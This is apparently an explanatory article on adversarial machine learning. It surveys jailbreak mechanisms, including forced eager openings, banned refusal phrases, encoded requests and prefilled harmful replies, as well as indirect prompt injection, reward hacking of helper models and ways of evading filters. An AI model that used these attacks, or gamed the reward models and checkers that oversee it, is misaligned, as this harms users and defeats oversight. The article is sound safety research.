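# AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems: why deployed models can be exploited and what defenders can do

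## The argument and the terms it uses

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing out its rules. Engineers choose a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The result is a model, such as a spam filter, an image classifier, which assigns labels to photographs, or a large language model, which generates text in chatbots and coding assistants. Because engineers did not write the model's rules, they cannot simply find a faulty line and correct it. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues observed in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that such models rarely handle every test case correctly and that short code patches cannot eliminate their errors.

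Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that deliberately exploit these errors, and of defences against them. A model's ability to withstand such attacks is called its robustness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024. Much of this research concerns outsiders who attack a finished product. AI safety researchers have a further reason to care, because developers also use models to train and check other models, and a weakness in the model doing the checking can harm the model being trained.

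### The vocabulary of attack

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model err, often one that would not mislead a person. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a cat that a classifier recognises correctly. After a change to the pixels that viewers can hardly see, the classifier labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini grants that nobody will profit from this mistake, but others can be dangerous. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that led classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and others that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

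The change can also be obvious. A malware author wants the detector to pass the file, whether or not the file looks like innocent software. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this example when they argued that research had focused too heavily on tiny alterations. They added that people who want to get past a copyright filter can rotate or distort an image however they like.

Attackers usually exploit language models through text. A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user enters) that gets a model to do something its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison, but comply when the user asks for the same explanation as dialogue for a chemist in a play. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that unlocks one answer.

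In a prompt injection, an attacker turns a model against its user by hiding instructions in material the model will read. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email when one message tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw like the one behind decades-old attacks on databases. They call this hidden variety *indirect* prompt injection, since security specialists also use "prompt injection" for cases where users type overriding instructions themselves.

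No defence works against everyone, so a claim that a system is secure needs a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. A bicycle lock that stops a passer-by with pliers may be useless against a thief with a power tool and ten minutes alone. Similarly, a spam filter may stop a sender who gets one try but fail against one who can first send a thousand variants to a test account.

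What the attacker knows matters a great deal. White-box access means access to a model's internal parameters, while black-box access means access only to its replies, which is what anyone with a chatbot account has. Grey-box access falls between the two, as when an attacker knows a model's general design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, while white-box tests serve mainly to show how a system fares against the worst adversary it could meet. A good test also uses adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or tunes against the particular defence in place.

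Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate. This can mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of targets for which at least one of many attempts succeeds. The two can differ greatly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

### Average and worst case

Developers usually judge a model by its average performance on typical inputs, but an attacker doesn't send typical inputs. A spam filter might misjudge only 1% of typical emails and still fail every time against a sender who can find, for any spam message, a rewording that gets past it.

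Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the distinction its standard mathematical form. Let $x$ be an input, such as an image, and $y$ its correct label, with both drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of cases the model will meet. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, and let the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measure how wrong the model's answer is. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the expected loss small:

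$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

To describe an attacker, one adds a set $S$ of allowed changes. For images, $S$ might contain every alteration that shifts no pixel by more than some small amount. The attacker sees the input, picks from $S$ the change $\delta$ that does the most damage, and only then does the model answer. Robust training therefore looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss small:

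$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big]$$

The defender tries to minimize (the outer minimum) the largest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change (the inner maximum). If this worst-case loss really is close to zero, then on all but a negligible share of inputs, no allowed change will fool the model, whatever search method the attacker uses. This is a much stronger claim than that the model withstood the attacks it was tested against.

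It also applies only to $S$. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs that kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests, and more than 64% when the attacker had no access to the model. On handwritten digits, a far easier task, the figures were above 89% and above 95%. All four results were measured against attackers who changed each pixel only slightly. The researchers also said that fuller notions of similarity between images were needed. For a chatbot, the natural $S$ would be any text a user can type, and nobody knows how to search such a set exhaustively.

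The formula can also understate the risk from someone looking for one dangerous answer. It averages the loss from the worst change to each input, but that person may choose which input to start from. The average can be low even when some inputs can still be exploited.

### The 2023 argument

Adam Gleave's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023) presents the conclusion that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group founded in 2022, drew for AI safety from this gap. The paper is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

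1. Current machine learning systems are exploitable.
2. Greater capability alone may not fix this.
3. Most alignment methods rely on helper models to train or check the main system.
4. A main system may exploit its helpers.
5. Developers should therefore make models more robust, or design alignment methods that still work when some models are not.

Researchers described adversarial examples in image classifiers in 2013, and by 2023 they had found similar weaknesses in language models, robot controllers and game-playing programs. Gleave knew of no system solving a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Ordinary software also has many vulnerabilities, but its security had improved so much that most attackers could not break into a major operating system, while exploiting a machine learning model was often "alarmingly easy".

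A decade of defensive work had produced partial protection, but at some loss of ordinary performance. One of the best image defences of 2022 came with certificates, which are proofs that no change within a stated limit could alter the model's answer. It could certify correct answers for 77.8% of images in a standard test, but only 54.6% when the limit was tripled, even though people still cannot see changes of that size. On unaltered images it scored 84%, which undefended models had reached four years earlier, while the best undefended model of the day scored 91%. Gleave called this sacrifice a "robustness tax", meaning the ordinary performance, usefulness or money that a developer gives up to gain resistance to attack.

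The claim about capability is more tentative, hence the word "may". Gleave based it partly on the finding that attackers could reliably beat a Go program stronger than any human player, and partly on the apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But the post also notes that greater capability often improves robustness, as when training on large general datasets helped image classifiers. The evidence available in 2023 showed that more capable models are not automatically more robust. It did not show whether the gap between average and worst-case performance would widen, stay the same or close as models grew.

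The part of the argument about alignment depends on a division of labour between models. Gleave calls the model being built to act in the world the *main system*, and any model that helps to train or check it a *helper*. The most common helper is a reward model. People compare a language model's answers and say which they prefer, and developers train the reward model to predict those judgements. Developers then train the main system further to earn high scores from the reward model. Other helpers search for inputs that make the main system misbehave, or examine its internal workings for signs of trouble.

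The attacker here need not be a person or have any intentions, because training itself pushes the main system towards whatever scores well. If the reward model mistakenly gives high marks to some kind of bad answer, training will tend to find that answer, as a human attacker would by trial and error. The result is reward hacking, which means getting a high training score in a way the designers did not want. This had already happened on a small scale, since reward models for language systems were known to score some gibberish highly. How far it goes depends on how strongly training rewards the exploit and how much the main system can learn about the helper. Gleave rated five families of alignment method on such grounds and judged none free of risk.

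Gleave worried more about exploitable helpers than about outsiders tricking a well-aligned main system, because a fooled helper may produce a main system with the wrong aims. Gleave saw tricking a well-aligned system as a danger chiefly if that system is supposed to restrain hostile people or other AI systems.

Defenders have two remedies. The first is to make models more robust, which is like fixing the security holes in a program. The second is fault tolerance, which means designing the whole system to stay safe when one of its models is exploited, much as a computer administrator limits what each program may do in case it is compromised. One way to achieve fault tolerance is isolation, since a main system that cannot query its checkers has less chance to learn how to fool them. Another is defence in depth, which uses several different safeguards so that an attacker must defeat all of them.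 Gleave preferred fault tolerance because it was the more neglected field, but acknowledged that it needed further work. Fault tolerance still requires a robust trusted core, but a small core is easier to secure than the whole system.

### What would count as a solution

Gleave sets what the post calls a "low bar" for robustness, which counts as solved if AI systems "cannot be practically exploited to cause catastrophic outcomes". Many successful attacks would be compatible with that, including widespread minor jailbreaks. Attackers could permanently trick systems into handing over 10% more in every trade. They could even divert most of a system's resources for a time, provided the damage was not permanent and they eventually ran out of such tricks.

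The post then divides the future into three cases, based on whether the solution comes before or after transformative AI. This term commonly means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

| When a solution arrives | Credence | Main reason to expect it | What follows for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | A new insight, or steady progress alongside capability | The best case, though a late solution leaves a vulnerable period |
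| After transformative AI | 45% | Far more money for the problem, and AI that does part of the research | Developers must build the first transformative systems with exploitable helpers |
| Never | 35% | Attacks improve as fast as defences | Even a well-aligned system can fall to a capable attacker |

These credences are subjective beliefs that the post's authors held in March 2023, not the results of a model or survey. The last two rows add up to an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives with the problem unsolved. The case for fault tolerance doesn't depend on a number that high. Even a one-in-three chance would be good reason to want alignment methods that still work when a helper system is fooled.

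A reader in the forum discussion of the post objected to the definition because "cannot be exploited" is different from "will not be exploited". An AI system that had seized control of the world might have many weaknesses but face nobody able to exploit them. On a loose reading of the definition, that system would count as robust, which is clearly not what anyone wants from a solution. The reader suspected that for some people this distinction nearly determines how much the research matters.

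The difficulty also arises in ordinary cases, because of the word "practically". In the "never" case, Gleave imagines that states or AI systems might not attack one another because they fear retaliation, or might sign something like an arms control treaty. The models would be as easy to break as before. Whether an attack that invites ruinous punishment counts as practical is a political question that no test of the model can settle. The definition works best if it leaves out deterrence and covers only what a willing attacker could do.

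### What its authors conceded

Gleave acknowledged that most of the evidence came from studies of image classifiers, small perturbations and then-current systems, which differ from the settings that matter for alignment. Some of the differences make the real problem harder, since real attackers are not limited to faint changes in pixels, while others make it easier. In the post's example, a self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 points for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs, and minus 10 for a crash. A prankster could use stickers to make the car circle the block, but could not make a crash score higher than avoiding one. If only catastrophe counts, this flawed reward model is good enough.

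Many known failures also look like plain incompetence. The defeated Go program, for example, was already known to struggle with positions that require careful counting. But the feared harm comes from a capable main system that went wrong in training because an incompetent helper was marking its work. This is the stronger reply to the objection that systems with such a poor understanding of the world are not about to threaten anyone, and may have outgrown the problem by the time they are capable enough to do so. Gleave accepted part of that objection, agreeing that adversarial examples were some evidence that transformative AI was further off, though the phenomenon was a decade old and forecasts should already have taken it into account.

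Finally, the post conceded that none of the separate problems was new. Safety researchers had discussed reward hacking for years, and also the possibility that a model might fool the tools meant to inspect it. The post contributed a common description of these problems as instances of adversarial robustness. If that description is right, a full solution to any one of them could probably be turned into a solution to the others. It also gives reason to doubt that reward hacking has a quick fix, since so many capable people failed to find one for images. The example of the car with the stickers is more encouraging. Guaranteeing only that the car won't crash is a much more modest goal than building a model that nobody can fool, and a developer might manage it without ever building such a model.

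## Why trained models have inputs that break them

Gleave's claim that models are exploitable by default rested mainly on the fact that past systems broke whenever someone attacked them hard enough. That record alone can't show whether future systems will break too, because the answer depends on why systems break. Researchers have proposed several causes, some for all trained models and some only for language models. A few are supported by theorems, all of which assume simplified data or idealised attackers. Others are supported by measurements on real models, and some are conjectures that fit what people have seen so far.

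### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that models much simpler than neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI, also have inputs that break them, provided the input consists of enough numbers. Early guesses had blamed the complexity of neural networks.

Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker moves every value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, going down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Every one of these changes lowers the total. With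 $\epsilon$ for the size of the step, $m$ for the average size of the weights and $n$ for the number of values, the total falls by

$$\epsilon\, m\, n = \tfrac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9$$

The score falls from +3, a confident "cat", to −2.9, a nearly as confident "not a cat". If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each change at random, the changes mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is then $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller. A classifier can therefore pass any number of tests with faint random noise and still fail against someone who knows which direction to change each value. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise hardly helps either. They attacked a network that read handwritten digits, changing the pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits easy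 for people to read. The network misread 89.4% of the attacked digits. Two networks trained on randomly altered digits misread 86.2% and 90.4%.

For linear models, simple arithmetic proves this. The same explanation was hypothesised for deep networks, but a later measurement showed that it doesn't describe them correctly. The evidence for it was that engineers deliberately keep networks close to linear to make them easier to train, and that the attack on the digits worked even though the researchers computed it as if the network were linear. If the hypothesis were right, a network's output should change at a steady rate along the straight path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the output along such paths and found that the rate changed repeatedly, more often than along paths in random directions. The linear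 account still shows that even simple models can have adversarial examples.

Deep networks can, in principle, avoid this weakness despite the arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough network can represent practically any function, including one that stays constant around each training image. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

### Patterns that predict well and break easily

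*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that models learn easily disturbed patterns because those patterns help predict the label. Training rewards accuracy, so a model can use any regularity that improves its predictions, whether or not a person can see it.

They defined this precisely for tasks with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is a function $f$ that assigns a number to each input, such as how furry an image looks. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to each input. The features that make a model vulnerable are useful but not robustly useful.

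To show that such features exist, the researchers took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes and altered each one imperceptibly so that an ordinary classifier put it in a wrong class. They then relabelled each photograph with that wrong class, so a person would see dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. The researchers trained a new classifier on only these relabelled photographs and tested it on untouched photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data.

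To check that visible content had not leaked into the new labels, the researchers ran a second version in which they always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, so that everything a person can see consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier still scored 43.7%. It can only have learned this from the imperceptible alterations, which must have contained information about the classes.

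The same idea explains why an attack developed on one model often works on another, since separately trained models tend to pick up the same fragile patterns. The researchers tested this on five network designs. Transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the mislabelled photographs.

These experiments establish that common image collections contain fragile but predictive features and that models use them, but not that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged counterexamples, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) classifies separately as "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of trained weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, arguing that a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone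 if they were as informative as natural ones. The disagreement matters in practice because training a new model might remove a quirk of the old one, but the new model can still learn any fragile patterns that are in the data.

### The trade-off with accuracy

If fragile features carry information, a model that ignores them should lose some accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this can happen for an artificial task simple enough to work through by hand.

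Each case has a label, $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability. One strong feature matches the label, say, 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each a random number with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can't disguise the strong feature, but can move the average of the weak ones from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The weak features then look exactly as they would if the case had the opposite label.

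Suppose a classifier is right in at least a share $1-\delta$ of ordinary cases. The theorem limits how often it can be right under attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The 19% comes from cases where the strong and weak features disagree. In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong feature is misleading and the weak ones are right. A classifier that errs only 1% of the time can be wrong in at most a fifth of these cases, so it must usually follow the weak features there. Under attack, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are misleading in 95% of cases. These look the same to the classifier as the original 5%, but the correct answer is reversed. The classifier is therefore right only where it would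 have been wrong before, which is at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all cases.

The result holds for any classifier and any amount of data. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave it as one reason for suggesting that the most capable systems of any period might be especially vulnerable. But the theorem concerns an invented task, and nobody has shown that photographs or language have the same structure. Tsipras and colleagues did see a matching pattern in real images, where robust training lowered ordinary accuracy once there was plenty of data, though it could raise accuracy when there were few training examples.

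*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) also objects to the task itself. It argues that the attacker goes too far, because an altered case really is more likely to belong to the other class, so a classifier that changes its answer is correct. Whether the trade-off exists thus depends on what counts as an adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues constructed a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training fails to find it. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) proved that for a broad class of learning methods, the trade-off disappears and protection grows with accuracy if the attacker can query the model only a limited number of times.

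Even taken at face value, the theorem describes a tradeoff between accuracy and security. A classifier that relies only on the strong feature gives up the last few points of accuracy but scores 95% with or without an attacker.

### Too little data, or too small a model

Another possibility is that robustness is an ordinary learning problem that needs more resources. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of points scattered in bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres, where each point consists of $d$ numbers. The clouds' overlap is small enough that a single example suffices to learn a classifier with 1% error. If an attacker may shift each number by a fixed small amount, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the learning algorithm. For $d = 150{,}528$ the square root is about 388,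 although the theorem leaves a constant factor open.

Not every kind of data requires extra training examples for robustness. In a second model of data, where each number is either +1 or −1, the requirement disappears for a classifier that first rounds every input back to one of those two values. Scanned digits are nearly black and white, which may be why researchers succeeded with digits long before they made progress on photographs. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on small photographs that resisted attack on almost all its training images but on only 47% of new ones, although it classified about 87% of new images correctly without an attack. One would expect this gap between robustness and accuracy on new images if the training set were too small.

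Model size may matter as well. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. A low value means that small changes to the input have only small effects. For $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each and a model with $p$ parameters, they proved that a model which fits the data closely must have

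$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Roughly $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about $n \times d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the inputs. The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise, the parameters stay within moderate bounds, and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a condition on how they spread through space. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without isoperimetry, a smooth fit may need only a number of parameters proportional to $n$. Researchers have also extended the original law from squared error to common measures of classification error, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) recounts.

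Bubeck and Sellke also made an estimate for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, and called it highly speculative. They guessed that the images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and concluded that a robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks researchers were then training for robustness on ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion. Many language models are now larger than the estimate, but their size is little evidence of security, because the law gives only a minimum size for smoothness on the training data. A model above that minimum may not be smooth, and it may not resist attack on new inputs.

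### Why safety training leaves gaps

A jailbreak gets a model to do something it is able to do but that its developer tried to suppress. This differs from the image of a cat misclassified as guacamole, which exposed something the classifier couldn't do. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why the suppression fails.

One cause is what researchers call competing objectives. Developers first train a language model to continue text plausibly, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict, for instance by specifying how the reply must begin. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal would then be an implausible continuation of that opening.

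The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual form, such as an encoding used to send files, without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues turned both ideas into attacks on the leading models of the time and tested them on 32 requests that the developers considered harmful. Telling GPT-4 to begin with an eager phrase produced harmful answers to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting. Forbidding the usual language of refusal produced harmful answers to 25%, and reversing those rules reduced the figure to zero. These controls suggest that the attacks worked for the proposed reason. On Anthropic's Claude v1.3, however, prescribing the opening produced no harmful answers when used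 alone.

The encoded requests gave the clearest evidence of mismatched generalisation. GPT-4 answered 34% of them harmfully, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't interpret them. Combined attacks were the most effective. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on each of the two stronger models. Claude had apparently been trained against harmful role play and refused all of it, but other attacks still worked.

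The researchers could not inspect how the companies had trained these models, so the two causes remain hypotheses with good experimental support. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further evidence for mismatched generalisation, drawn from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still sorts jailbreaks by the same two causes. Of the 19 earlier detectors it lists, 18 cover attacks through competing objectives and only 10 cover attacks through mismatched generalisation.

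Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not fix either problem. Developers train models for conflicting aims, and making a model larger does not remove the conflict. A more capable model can also follow more forms of request, some of which safety training may have missed. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Refusals that go only a few words deep

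Safety training may also be shallow, mainly changing the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two small open models, Llama-2 and Gemma, with their versions from before safety training. Language models write one token at a time, and when given a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, each model's two versions differed greatly in their predictions for the first few tokens and much less after that.

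Other tests supported the same conclusion. The safety-trained Llama-2 opened with one of two stock refusal phrases in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests. When the researchers started the replies of the version without safety training with an apology and the beginning of a refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Those few words reduced harmful replies nearly as much as safety training did. When the researchers instead supplied enough opening words of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models continued it more than half the time.

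Qi and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the training examples. People who write example answers to harmful requests refuse from the start, so no example begins to explain how to commit a burglary and then stops and refuses. Later, when the model is trained on its own replies, it already opens with a refusal, so it never starts a harmful answer and learns to stop partway. The researchers found that adding examples of such recoveries made the models more resistant.

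The measurements come from small models that are now old, and the explanation was at first informal. Later papers have developed the theory. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the training signal is strongest for early tokens whichever standard method a developer uses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that the shallow pattern follows from language models' tendency to continue a text as it began. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats shallowness as an established fact about current models, but it cites Qi and colleagues as evidence, so it isn't independent confirmation. In its own design, the model makes the decision in an explicit assessment that it writes before replying.

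### One stream of text

Prompt injection has a separate cause, which is that models receive instructions and data through a single channel. The first section compared this to an old flaw in database systems, called SQL injection after the language used to write database commands. A website might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a name, so a visitor who typed a fragment of a command instead could make the database run it.

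*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 blog post by the UK National Cyber Security Centre's technical director David C, compares the two attacks. SQL injection has a complete remedy. The website first sends the database a command with blanks, then supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. In the post's example of prompt injection, a recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements, and the applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve the candidate. The model has no separate slot for the CV. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in its workings distinguishes instructions from the material it was asked to judge.

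To defend against prompt injection, developers can label the data in a model's input or train the model to give priority to its instructions. David C regards these measures as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. He doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way they could eliminate SQL injection. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its powers. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to restrict what a fooled model can do.

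Current models read instructions and data as a single stream. The expert judgement in the blog is that the resulting problem may never be fully mitigated, not that it is certain to be permanent. People also read orders and documents with the same eyes, yet few recruiters would obey an instruction in a CV, so a single channel doesn't make confusion inevitable. But it does mean that models must use learned judgement to tell instructions from data, whereas a database can use a fixed rule.

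### What the theorems rule out

Several researchers have tried to prove that no amount of work will make language models safe from manipulation. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a blend of two text generators. The bad one has a share $\alpha$, which safety training may have made tiny, and the good one has the rest. A prompt changes the balance, because text that the bad generator would be more likely to write is evidence that the bad generator is at work. Suppose each sentence of a prompt favours the bad generator by an average factor of $e^{\beta}$. After $k$ sentences the odds of bad to good are typically about

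$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\; e^{\beta k}$$

If the bad share $\alpha$ starts at one in a million and $\beta$ is 1, about 14 sentences are enough to make the odds even. Making $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller adds only about seven more sentences. The theorem implies that if a model retains any tendency to behave badly, a long enough prompt will bring it out.

This holds only if the blend is a fair description of the model and each added sentence keeps separating the two generators, however long the prompt becomes. Wolf and colleagues found some support for both assumptions in tests on LLaMA models. The theorem doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour altogether, and a strict limit on the length of prompts and conversations could make the required prompt too long to enter. It also covers only the model, not any other safeguards around it.

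*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter placed in front of a model cannot tell some harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computing to open, with no shortcut. The attacker locks a harmful request inside the puzzle. An innocent request can be worded in many ways, and the attacker uses the puzzle to choose among them, so the resulting prompt looks just like an innocent one. The model recovers the puzzle from the wording, opens it and carries out the harmful request. The filter doesn't have time to open the puzzle.

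The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, and that the filter is much weaker than the model and cannot see its internal workings. It also concerns a model built to behave this way, which the researchers concede may look contrived. A second theorem covers filters on the model's replies, even filters with more computing time than the model. It assumes that harm is hard to recognise, and the researchers point out that harmful replies are easy to filter when they are easy to spot.

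Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee, since no fast filter works for every conceivable model, but they don't show how often a particular filter fails on a particular model. They also don't rule out filters that are as capable as the model or that read its internal signals. Ball and colleagues answer that anyone with a trustworthy filter that capable might as well use it in place of the model, but this overlooks cases where the filter's job is narrower than the model's. The encoded requests of 2023 were a practical example of a filter being less capable than the model it protects, since a filter that couldn't read the code would have let them through.

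*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) treats a model as an analytic function, a very smooth kind whose values in any small region determine its values everywhere. No such model can exactly meet one requirement on harmful inputs and a different one on harmless inputs, but analytic functions can come as close as one likes to meeting both if the two sets of inputs lie in separate regions.

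*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. Many policies have no such algorithm. One example is a rule against programs that do harm when run, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. Any filter for such a rule makes infinitely many mistakes.

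Amer and colleagues note that infinitely many mistakes can still be a negligible share of the filter's decisions on the inputs it receives in practice, and the theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. Exact enforcement is possible in principle if outputs have a maximum length. It is also possible with a monitor that checks each action of a running program and can stop the program before it takes any action on a list of harmful ones.

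### How much of this is structural?

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an essay from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that jailbreaks are fundamental to machine learning because a model learns the boundary between what to answer and what to refuse from examples, and no boundary learned that way is perfect. This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that some exploitable input will remain, not how hard that input is to find or how much damage it can do. The essay adds that developers can harden their defences considerably.

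More data, larger models and better training could remove several of the causes. More data would make up for a shortage of examples, and a larger model for a shortage of parameters, although under Bubeck and Sellke's law the number of parameters needed grows with the number of examples. Refusals are shallow because of gaps in the training examples, and filling some of those gaps has already helped. It is less clear whether mismatched generalisation can be removed. Developers can close each gap they know of, but every new ability may open others, so they may have to keep closing gaps for as long as models gain abilities.

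Some causes would remain even with much more data of the same kind. Training for accuracy alone rewards a model for using fragile features, because those features also predict the label in the added examples. The remedy is to train for a different objective, such as the worst-case loss defined in the first section. The conflict between helpfulness and refusal also comes from the objectives developers set, and the shared channel comes from the model's design. Developers could overcome these causes, but only with new objectives and new designs.

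The remaining limits, which no skill can remove, rule out only perfect security or security without a tradeoff. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can keep 99% accuracy under attack, but one can keep 95%. No filter can enforce an undecidable rule about text without error, but a monitor can enforce a rule about actions. None of these theorems rules out the modest goal that Gleave set in 2023 of preventing practical exploits with catastrophic results. The vulnerability can therefore fairly be called structural in models trained and built in the usual ways, but no one has proved that it is structural in every possible learning system.

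## Why attackers have the advantage, and whether that can change

Models trained in the usual ways are likely to keep having exploitable inputs, so their security depends on how well defenders can keep attackers from finding them. Attackers start with four advantages: they can study the defence before choosing an attack, they need only one success, they can try again after a failure, and they can use what they learn from one model against another.

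The first advantage is that attackers move after the developer. Once a model is released, it stays the same while attackers examine it, so its developer is much like a rock-paper-scissors player who has to show a hand first and loses every round. The worst-case loss defined in the first section reflects this order. Developers who test a new defence only on old attacks reverse it, because they already know the attacks, which were designed without knowledge of the defence.

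Attackers can reuse an attack on different models partly because separately trained models tend to learn the same fragile patterns. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives an example from the board game Go. FAR.AI trained an attack against one strong program, KataGo, then played it unchanged against two others. It won about 3% of games, which is low but better than human professionals manage. A Go player on the team learned the idea behind the attack and, after a few games of trial and error, could frequently beat one of the two programs.

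Attacks computed on an open language model now work less well when copied directly to companies' own models, because the companies' training methods have diverged. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, discussed this in "Is Offense or Defense Dominant?", a summer 2026 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*.

### The arithmetic of retries

If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

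$$1-(1-p)^k$$

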